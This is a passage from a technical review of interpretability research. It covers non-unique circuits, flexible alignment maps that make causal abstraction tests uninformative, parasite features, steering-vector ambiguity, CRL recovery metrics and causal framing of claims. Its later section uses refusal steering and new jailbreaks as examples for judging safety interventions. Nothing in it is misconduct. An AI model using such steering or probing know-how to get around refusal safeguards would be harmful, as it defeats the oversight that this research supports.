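This is only a small step towards language models, because the enumerated part is still tiny and the task has two possible answers. A circuit for XOR needs to get only four inputs right, whereas a circuit in a language model has to match the model on many different sentences. But a language model also contains vastly more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

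### Circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The main idea is that a model's output is a sum of many contributions, and different subsets of them can have nearly the same sum. Suppose 20 components each contribute between 0 and 1 to the score of the right answer. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and every choice has a sum between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 1,000 equal steps, at least one step must contain the sums of 185 or more subsets, so those sums differ by at most 0.01. If the right answer leads by more than 0.01 with one of these subsets, swapping it for another won't change the prediction.

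Experiments differ on whether the circuits found for a single task are interchangeable. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changes the input statistics while keeping the task fixed, and finds that the discovery algorithm returns different but functionally interchangeable circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varies seven choices an analyst has to make, and finds circuits that are not interchangeable. These results are compatible, because changing the inputs needn't have the same effect as changing the analytic choices. But an analyst who finds only one circuit can't tell whether other circuits for the task would be interchangeable with it.

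Coarse descriptions of a circuit may be more stable than detailed ones. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) contrasts the evidence for multiple circuits with earlier findings that coarse circuit structure stays consistent across training and model scale. Two analysts could therefore agree that a model suppresses a repeated name but disagree about which connections do it.

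### Alignment maps that can do anything

With enumeration, every candidate at least has to fit the network's own neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens if the alignment map φ can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

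- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem covers interventions with values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones that experimenters normally use.

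In the proof, φ itself computes the algorithm's variable from the activation, which is possible because each activation identifies its input. It stores the variable in one coordinate and everything else in the others. Swapping that coordinate between two runs creates combinations that no input produces, so φ⁻¹ can be defined to map each of them to an activation that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, φ is a lookup table that contains the algorithm, so IIA is perfect whether or not the network computes anything similar.

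Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on a three-layer network that did the shapes task with vectors instead of shapes. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm with Y₁ and Y₂ fell in the third layer, which would usually suggest that the variables are no longer there in a simple form. IIA was nearly perfect in every layer when they used a flexible non-linear map, and it exceeded 80 per cent even in a network with random weights.

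They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent IIA on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

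These results make unrestricted causal abstraction uninformative, because a test that random networks pass can't show that a trained network uses an algorithm. The maps didn't always succeed, however. IIA stayed around 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step, perhaps because the map was too small. IIA was also low when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, but testing on ordinary held-out sentences isn't enough, because random models can pass that test too.

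### Restricting the maps

The natural reply is to allow only linear maps or rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, since a rotation can't act as an arbitrary lookup table. In the 410-million-parameter model, IIA with a linear map also rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as we would hope from a test of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find the preference for linear maps intuitively appealing but say they can't formally justify it. A linear map may also miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly.

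Linear maps can also be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model, with value −1 when a sentence's subject is male and +1 when it is female. Nothing in the model reads this neuron, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the model chooses between "is" and "are" using another direction, with value −0.5 for a singular subject and +0.5 for a plural one. The (gender, number) coordinates are then (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman".

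A rotation can combine the two directions into one at 45 degrees between them. If we take "the man" as the base and copy its coordinate along the diagonal from "the woman", the activation moves by (1, 1):

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The second number is now exactly the value for a plural, so the model writes "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. The paper calls the result a parasite feature, in which the alignment map connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a different direction that steers the output.

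In this example, pairs with the same gender would reveal the mistake. If base and source are both about a woman, the swap changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" where the false algorithm predicts "are". Deleting the gender neuron would also reveal it, because the verb wouldn't change. Real directions are rarely so clearly inactive. *Parasite Features* also reports such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the maps is therefore necessary, but even then a high IIA needs support from other experiments.

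### Steering vectors

Steering raises a similar problem without an algorithm. If adding a vector makes a model more formal, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is the model's representation of formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many other vectors would have the same effect. Suppose the later layers compute twice the first number of an activation and ignore the second. Then (1, 0) and (1, 5) are equally good steering vectors:

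(3, 1) + (1, 0) = (4, 1), with output 2·4 = 8
(3, 1) + (1, 5) = (4, 6), with output 2·4 = 8

For small changes, steering a real network with vector v at strength α has roughly this form:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

The matrix J contains the sensitivity of each output to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to a steering vector v does not change its effect on the outputs. The same is true of every multiple of v₀, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent to v.

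This ambiguity is limited, because behaviour still determines the part of the vector that affects the output. In the example, the first entry must be 1 and only the second is arbitrary. Marconato and colleagues have similar results for next-token predictions.

The argument also requires J to map some nonzero directions to zero. J differs between prompts, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may matter for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalent vectors as having the same effect on every prompt, so v₀ would have to have no effect on the later layers' output for any prompt. There may be few such directions, or none. At the last layer, the diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues rules them out. For real models, the safer claim is that many directions have very little effect.

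The experiments support this weaker claim. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at a middle layer for five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness. They computed each vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, then added a random vector of length one at a right angle to it. The workshop version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that the altered vectors kept 95 to 100 per cent of the original effect. The longer version reports the difference between the two vectors' effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d), which averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below its threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. With 50 random directions per trait, the average exceeded that threshold for sentiment in both models (0.27 and 0.29) and for politeness in Llama (0.24).

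A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is unlikely to have much to do with formality, so adding one should have little effect. The test is also less demanding when the steering vector is longer, because adding a random vector of length one turns a steering vector of length one by 45 degrees but one of length ten by only about 6 degrees.

Comparing two ways of computing the steering vector gives only weak evidence that the resulting vectors are equivalent. For sentiment in Llama, the vector from principal component analysis pointed in a largely opposite direction to the other vector (cosine −0.54), yet their effects differed by only 0.19. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so about half of such vectors should steer the wrong way if they steer at all. The difference would also be small if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

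The ambiguity hardly matters to someone who only wants more formal text, provided the extra component has no unwanted effects on other concepts. It matters more to someone who compares steering vectors over time to see whether a model's representation has changed, because the ignored part of the vector could differ while the behaviour stays the same. The workshop abstract lists independence, sparsity, several environments and consistency across layers as assumptions that could restore identifiability. The first three are familiar from CRL.

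### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

If many algorithms fit one network, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to say what either does. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call this relation between networks interpretive equivalence. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In the approximate version of the definition, this only has to nearly hold.

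Nobody can list all those networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples some. It alters components that lie outside a model's circuit for the task, which should produce variants with the same interpretation. It then measures how well a linear map turns the activations of one model into those of another. If two models share an interpretation, a model should be closer to its own variant than to the other model only about half the time. In n rounds with two comparisons each, let s be the number of times the model's own variant is at least as close. The score is

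1 − |s/n − 1|

With ten rounds, s = 10 gives a score of 1, s = 15 gives 0.5 and s = 20 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. For each procedure, they generated 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. Scores were high between models with the same procedure and low between models with different ones. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the score also reflects broad similarity between procedures.

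They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia family. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M on this task and apply the findings to the 2.8-billion-parameter version. But the families also differ in training data and tokenization, which may explain some of the gap. A stronger test would use models from one family that solve the task in different ways.

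Congruity doesn't require naming the algorithm, but other ambiguities remain. It relies on a circuit to determine which components may be altered, and that circuit may not be unique. The theory also depends on which alignments are allowed. If all of them are, the result of Sutter and colleagues means that almost any circuit implements any interpretation, which makes the comparison uninformative. Sun and Toneva accept that one model has several interpretations at different levels of detail, and argue that a useful notion of equivalence has to depend on the chosen level.

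### When several explanations are a problem

Some of this variety is harmless because the descriptions make the same predictions, so we can choose between them for convenience. "NAND and OR" and "neither AND nor NOR" predict the same result for every experiment once we translate the labels. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motion.

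Other explanations agree only because nobody has done the experiment that would separate them. Examples are the neuron that might compute OR or copy NAND, and the inactive gender neuron. In these cases at least one explanation is wrong, even if both score perfectly on the original test. For the models with random weights, the algorithm is more obviously wrong, since the models can't do the task it describes. A pragmatist who only asks that an explanation predict and control behaviour should also object to such explanations, because they will fail once someone relies on the untested prediction.

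Redundant circuits are harder to classify, because several explanations can be true at once. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) points to the backup heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, which take over when an experimenter disables the main ones. A circuit without the backups can correctly describe how the model usually produces the name but still be a poor guide to stopping the model from producing it.

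## Whether identified features can be controlled one at a time

Someone who steers a model towards the past tense usually wants nothing else about the text to change. CRL seems to offer this control. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that latent coordinates have a fixed meaning if they are the same in every solution, "enabling us to interpret them and intervene on them". CRL researchers mostly test whether learned coordinates can be interpreted, by scoring how well they match known latents. Mueller and colleagues scored a set of features this way, then steered them to see what else changed.

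### How CRL scores recovery

For d latents and the best pairing π, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) from the earlier experiments is

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |corr(cᵢ, ĉ_π(i))|

A low MCC doesn't show what went wrong. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, build on a more detailed set of scores: disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I), to which they add explicitness (E). To compute them, a researcher trains classifiers to predict each concept from the features and records how important each feature is for each concept. With d concepts and m features,

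Dᵢ = 1 − H(importances of feature i across concepts) / log d
Cⱼ = 1 − H(importances of all features for concept j) / log m

where H is the entropy after rescaling the importances to sum to 1. It is zero if all the importance is in one place. Informativeness is the classifiers' accuracy, and explicitness is high if very simple classifiers are accurate enough.

Suppose that three features predict two concepts with these importances:

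| | Tense | Sentiment | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.37 | 1 | |

Each feature predicts a single concept, so every feature's disentanglement score, D, is 1. Tense is split evenly between two of the three features, so its completeness score, C, is 1 − log 2/log 3 = 0.37. If feature 3 divided its importance 90 to 10 between sentiment and tense, its D would fall to 0.53. Completeness also depends on the size of the dictionary, since a concept spread evenly over ten of 10,000 features still has a C of 0.75.

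Eastwood and colleagues connect these scores to identifiability. Perfect scores correspond to the following equivalence classes:

| Perfect scores | Latents identified up to |
|---|---|
| I and E | An invertible linear map |
| D, C and I | Order and an elementwise function |
| D, C, I and E | Order and sign |
| MCC | Order and scale |

The first row is not enough for steering with one feature, because even the feature that correlates best with tense could mix tense and sentiment. Mueller and colleagues argue that perfect scores on all four measures would let researchers predict the effects of steering by linear extrapolation.

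### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is labeled active, past, negative and fantasy. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. For some runs, they oversampled sentences labeled both science and positive, which raised the correlation between those labels to as much as 1. The concepts in the test sentences stayed uncorrelated.

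They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations and sparse shift autoencoders on the differences between activations. They compared these with public SAEs, single neurons, and linear probes trained on the labels.

Probes had the highest MCC until the training correlation reached 0.9. TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders did best among the methods without labels. The sparse shift autoencoders' MCC stayed level even at a correlation of 1, and Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this. But the theorem requires some pairs in which one concept changes without the other, and at a correlation of 1, "science" and "positive" always change together.

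Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of SAE, while completeness was low. Mueller and colleagues then trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. Accuracy levelled off at about ten features for most kinds of SAE, but was still rising at 50 for ReLU SAEs (the ordinary kind with an L1 penalty). So most features tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features, or more in ReLU SAEs.

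### Steering one feature

For each concept value, such as "past", Mueller and colleagues chose the feature that correlated with it most and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the final layer measured how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. Then

selectivity = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|
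independence = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

where the sums cover only the values of other concepts. Selectivity is high if the feature for "past" changes little apart from tense. Independence is high if steering the features for other concepts has little effect on "past". Both scores can exceed 1. The table gives averages, with the best single score in brackets:

| Method and training correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
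|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE, 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU SAE, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK SAE, 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK SAE, 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift autoencoder, 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
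| Sparse shift autoencoder, 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

For "past", the sum covers nine values of the other three concepts. A selectivity of 0.29 means that these nine values together changed 3.4 times as much as "past" did, an average of about 38 per cent as much each. At 0.84, the best average selectivity in the table, that figure falls to about 13 per cent. Steering raised the intended concept, but in every row the other concepts changed more in total, on average, than the intended one.

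Sparse shift autoencoders had the best single scores for independence (1.67) and selectivity (1.29), but their average selectivity was lower than that of TopK SAEs in all four comparisons. This is disappointing for a method with a theorem showing that it recovers concepts up to order and scale. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sparse shift autoencoders used the final layer and the other SAEs used a middle one. Higher training correlations had no consistent effect on any method.

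The feature that best detects a concept may not be the one that controls it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the final probe's output. These features had much larger effects, but their selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

None of these SAEs had high completeness, so the experiment doesn't test what would happen with perfect recovery. It does show that manipulating a feature that tracks one concept can change several concepts.

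### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features together and compared the result with the sum of the features' separate effects. The match was nearly perfect, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. They call such features disjoint, meaning that their effects don't interact.

Disjoint features can still be unselective. Suppose that steering a tense feature raises the log-odds of "past" by 2 and "positive" by 1, while steering a sentiment feature raises them by 1 and 2, respectively. If steering both features raises each log-odds by 3, the effects add perfectly, although each feature changes both concepts. Additivity means that the separate effects predict the combined effect, whereas selectivity requires each feature to have no effect on the other's concept.

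An experimenter who has measured the whole table could still use additivity to cancel the side effects, if the effects also scale with strength. In this example, adding two units of the first feature and subtracting one of the second would change "past" by 2·2 − 1 = 3 and "positive" by 2·1 − 2 = 0. This may not work for concepts outside the table, or if the entries change from one text to the next.

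For the sparse shift autoencoders, additivity may be partly automatic because they changed the final layer, where the probes were also applied, and both their decoder and the probes' scores are linear. For the other SAEs, additivity is more informative because later layers could have produced interactions. It also makes it less likely that strong steering caused the side effects by pushing the network into a chaotic state.

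The experiment covers four categorical concepts, formulaic sentences and two fairly small models. Mueller and colleagues chose this setting because it gives exact labels, and they leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often such failures occur in practice. Measured spillover could easily be greater with more concepts, because there would be more places to look for side effects. A larger model might separate concepts better, but the table shows little improvement from 70 million to 2 billion parameters.

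Other experiments show that useful control is possible without clean separation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds that adding a direction from principal component analysis reliably changes a model's output language across several model families. The best layer varies, and removing the direction doesn't completely erase the language. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that easily computed statistics of an SAE feature partly predict the side effects of steering it, but which statistics are predictive depends on the model and the dictionary.

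### When the recovery scores mislead

The recovery scores might have been too high. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues built artificial codes whose relation to the latents they knew exactly, so any wrong score had to come from the metric.

Correlated latents inflate the MCC. Let two latents have correlation ρ, and let each learned coordinate contain one latent plus ε times the other. The correlation between a coordinate and its main latent is

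(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For ε = 0.5, the formula gives an MCC of 0.89 when the latents are independent, as in the earlier example, and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, even though the coordinates are equally mixed in both cases. The MCC approaches 1 only as ρ approaches 1 or −1, although Yao and colleagues write that it would be 1 for such a mixture.

Disentanglement and MCC scores can be perfect even when latents are missing. A code that contains only one of ten independent latents still has a disentanglement score of 1, and its MCC is also 1 if the metric scores only matched pairs. When a code has more dimensions than there are latents, the scores can be too low or too high. A code that stores each latent as a sine and a cosine loses no information, but its MCC is only about 0.85. A code that mixes all the latents has a disentanglement score of 0.42 when it has 1.5 times as many dimensions as latents,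 and 0.80 when it has ten times as many.

Small samples are also a problem because the best of many random features will correlate with a concept by chance. For a random code with m entries and n samples, Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate MCC floor of √(2 log m / n). They report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when m/n is 0.5, and advise against trusting the MCC when m/n is above 0.1. The 0.83 seems to come from a very small sample, since the floor they list beside it fits ten entries and 20 samples. For 4,096 entries and 400 samples, the formula gives only about 0.20, even though m/n is over 10. The ratio alone is a poor guide for large codes, and scoring a random code of the same size is safer.

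Mueller and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They used uncorrelated test concepts and selected features on the training sentences before computing the MCC on the test sentences. The length of the SAE codes may have inflated D, but Gemma's 2,304 neurons also far outnumber the four concepts, and their D wasn't high. Generous scoring probably explains little of the gap between tracking and control.

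Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on CRL and nonlinear ICA, of which 25 used the MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. R² is more robust to correlation and noise, but a perfect R² shows recovery only up to a linear map.

Yao and colleagues treat each learned coordinate as a measurement of one or more latents. Their score from the earlier simulation, called T-MEX, tests each coordinate against each latent and counts the results that disagree with the theory. For N latents, M coordinates and K predicted dependencies, a perfect representation has an expected score of at most

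α(MN − K) + (1 − β)K

where α is the tests' false-alarm rate and β is their power to detect real dependence. In the simulation, one coordinate should have depended on one of three latents. With α = 0.05 and full power, false alarms alone would give an average score of 0.1, so the good estimate's 0.12 was about as low as one could expect.

T-MEX handles correlated concepts better than the MCC does, but it requires labels for all of them, and its tests lose power as the number of concepts grows. It also measures only how a coordinate depends on the concepts, so steering a feature with a perfect score could still change several concepts. Yao and colleagues likewise call identification "necessary but not sufficient" for the causal estimates discussed earlier.

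### Making the directions orthogonal

Overlapping directions may also cause side effects. If two unit-length directions are 60 degrees apart, adding one unit of the first also raises the reading along the second by 0.5. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) try to reduce this overlap by changing both the dictionary and the model.

Their theory assumes that the model reads each feature by taking the inner product of its direction with the activation. If an experimenter changes one feature by δ, the resulting error in the output has an upper bound. The part of this bound due to the intervention is proportional to

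δ² · (average over features of Σ cos² of the angles to all other features)

However, the sum can't be small in a large dictionary. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, a classical inequality that Miller and colleagues cite implies that its average is at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. The bound therefore allows a lot of interference even for the best possible dictionary. Real networks may have less interference, because they don't have to read every feature in this way.

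Miller and colleagues further trained an SAE of this size for Gemma-2-2B, adding a penalty on overlap between its directions. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE halfway through the model so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on math problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, didn't fall.

They found 12 features for male first names and swapped each for every other in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of the answers without the penalty and 74.9 per cent with the strongest penalty, while mathematical accuracy hardly changed. In one case they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer, 624 pages a year.

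The evidence on side effects is weaker. The overlap between the original and altered answers rose from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, but fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two milder ones. The set of active SAE features also changed slightly less with the strongest penalty and more with the others. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a character's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, so correct answers don't show that the method would separate concepts that are relevant to each other.

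*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, credits this approach with making features more identifiable. But the features belong to the modified model, so they don't explain the original one. Mueller and colleagues found in an experiment that features that didn't interact still had overlapping effects on the output, so they suspect that methods that optimise for orthogonality may fail to find independent mechanisms.

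### Why the same feature works in one context and fails in another

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ask when steering with a direction v will promote a concept. They measure the concept by the total probability of a set of tokens that express it. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, let r be 1 for tokens in the set and 0 for the rest, and let J be the matrix of sensitivities of the logits to the activation. For a small intervention,

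change in probability ≈ σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · corr_p(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ_p and the correlation weight each token by its probability. They call the factors capacity (how much the direction changes the output at all), responsiveness (how much room the context leaves for the concept) and alignment (whether the change favours the concept's tokens).

Suppose "was" and "is" are the only likely next words, each with a probability of 50 per cent, and steering raises the logit of "was" by 0.1 and lowers that of "is" by 0.1. The factors are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so "was" gains about 5 percentage points. If the context makes "was" only 1 per cent likely, the same logit changes give factors of about 0.02, 0.1 and 1, and "was" gains only 0.2 percentage points.

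Shafran and Geva tested steering on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To first order, the effect of steering is the product of three factors (capacity, responsiveness and alignment), so some drop is unavoidable when one of them is low. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed that concept.

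At a typical layer, the output was effectively sensitive to only 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the activation's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. The best direction for promoting a concept also changed. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from one context kept at most 40 per cent of its alignment in another.

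The results also show that improving control over a concept can make detection less accurate. When Shafran and Geva restricted linear probes to directions with high capacity, the median steering score rose by between 17 per cent (Llama) and 118 per cent (Gemma), while the median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

They didn't measure side effects on other concepts, but the same formula applies to them. If r marks the tokens for positive sentiment and v is a tense direction, the product gives the unwanted change in sentiment. Steering is selective only if this product is close to zero for every other concept. Since J and p depend on the text, a direction could be selective in a restaurant review but not in a news report. For the same reason, a table of measured effects used to cancel side effects may need new entries for each context.

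### The premise that identifiability leaves out

Even perfectly identified features may not be controllable one at a time. An activation might contain two numbers that are exactly tense and sentiment, and an SAE might recover both perfectly, with every recovery score equal to 1. If later layers compute the output's positivity as the sentiment number plus half the tense number, raising the tense feature by 2 still raises positivity by 1. This can happen because identifiability theorems concern how concepts determine activations and don't restrict how activations determine outputs, which is what steering depends on.

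Inferring that identified variables can be controlled requires assuming that later layers respond to an altered activation as they would to a text in which only the corresponding concept had changed. This would justify calling the change an intervention on that concept, but the intervention could still affect other concepts. For example, if a model has learned that reviews in the past tense are more positive, rewriting a review in the past tense might also make the model represent it as more positive, and steering that reproduced this effect would be faithful to the model. Controlling concepts one at a time also requires assuming that they don't influence each other as the model computes its output.

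Some of the spillover that Mueller and colleagues measured could be of this faithful kind, since both models learned from natural text, where concepts such as science and the passive voice may occur together. Most of it probably wasn't, because the final-layer probes identify each concept accurately on test sentences where the four concepts vary independently. Actually changing a sentence's tense must therefore leave the sentiment probe's output mostly the same. A more direct test would be to change one label in a generated sentence, record how far every probe's log-odds move, and compare this with the effect of steering the corresponding feature.

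## What the approach requires of an interpretability claim, and the case against it

A paper might report that a language model has a "refusal feature" because a probe predicts refusals, a steering vector causes them, or an SAE feature has a convincing label. In their position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues argue that such a claim should specify its estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the interventions that would test it, and the equivalence class of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

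Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers make a causal claim about a network's internals when they write that a circuit "computes" a function or a feature "controls" a capability, even if they don't use the word "cause". Causal claims differ in strength, and evidence for a weak one doesn't establish a stronger one. Even the right kind of evidence can leave several answers open, as it did for the tiny networks with tens of thousands of perfect explanations. If a paper doesn't say which answers remain, its readers can't predict where the finding will stop holding. Joshi and colleagues cite findings that did, such as probes that failed on new data and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

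### The causal ladder

Judea Pearl's causal ladder ranks questions as associational, interventional or counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with refusal. Let h be the model's representation at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies.

An association question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If a probe on a layer predicts refusals well, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal or that later layers use the information.

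To answer an intervention question, the experimenter replaces the representation h with h̃ and tests whether p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y). A difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

A counterfactual question is about a single run. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on one prompt, which change to the activations would have made the model refuse? A correct answer needn't apply to any other prompt.

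The last two are easy to confuse because both involve changing something. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful prompts, and 60 after we add a steering vector. The vector may have turned 10 answers into refusals and left the rest alone, or it may have turned 30 answers into refusals and 20 refusals into answers. The average effect is the same, but a safety team would much prefer the first case.

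Putting a claim on the right rung of the causal ladder doesn't settle what to call a feature. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a direction separates honest from dishonest answers in a dataset where the honest answers are also more formal, so "honesty" and "formality" fit the direction equally well. The researchers propose tying the label to both the feature and the contrasting examples used to find it, and testing whether the label still fits with other contrasting examples.

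### Matching the guarantee to the task

Researchers don't always need the strongest form of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues suggest a minimum for three tasks:

| Task | Minimal equivalence class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | A linear boundary between two classes remains linear |
| Steering | Blockwise | A concept may occupy several dimensions of one subspace |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | The edit has to reach one element and leave the others alone |

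For example, if formality takes up a three-dimensional block that contains nothing else, someone who wants more formal text only needs to know which block it is.

The match is looser than the table suggests. Blockwise recovery allows curved distortions within a block. If a learned coordinate is the cube of sentiment, adding 1 to it raises a text's sentiment from 0 to 1, but from 2 to only about 2.08. Steering by adding a fixed vector therefore requires some knowledge of the scale, while copying the block's values from another text doesn't. Elementwise recovery includes blockwise recovery, but it doesn't include affine recovery if the elementwise functions can be curved, although Joshi and colleagues write that it includes both. A straight boundary such as sentiment + formality = 1 becomes a curve when both learned coordinates are cubes.

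Joshi and colleagues leave the weakest equivalence class that is sufficient in practice to be determined by experiment. The selectivity results suggest that no equivalence class alone will guarantee that steering changes only the intended concept, since steering features that tracked one concept still changed several.

### Transfer to new distributions

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues draw on transportability, the part of causal inference that covers when an effect measured in one setting holds in another, to address whether interpretability claims generalise. In their example, a steering vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts might not work on other prompts, in other models or after deployment.

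In the simplest case, transport is a matter of reweighting. Suppose a vector raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points on harmful chat requests and by 5 points on harmful coding requests. If 90 per cent of the test prompts are chat, the measured effect is 0.9·40 + 0.1·5 = 36.5 points. If only 20 per cent of the requests after deployment are chat, we should expect 0.2·40 + 0.8·5 = 12 points. In general,

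new effect = Σ_z effect(z) · p_new(z)

where z is the type of request. This calculation requires the effect within each type to stay the same, and every type that occurs after deployment to have occurred in the tests. A new kind of jailbreak violates the second condition, and reweighting can't help with it.

None of this requires a unique feature. A steering vector that mixes three concepts can transfer if its effect is stable within each type of request. Even a perfectly identified feature can have different effects in different contexts, as Shafran and Geva's work on steering suggests. Identifiability probably helps most with choosing z. For example, if we know a vector mixes harmfulness with topic, we know to measure its effect separately for each topic.

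Joshi and colleagues describe failures of model editing as "predictable consequences of unexamined transportability assumptions". So far, the predictions have mostly come after the failures, and the researchers acknowledge that testing such predictions in advance remains future work.

### How papers word their claims

To see how often wording goes beyond evidence, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published from 2021 to 2026. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its language. A probe is on the first rung and activation patching is on the second, while phrases such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" count as third-rung language. A claim has a gap if its language is on a higher rung than its method.

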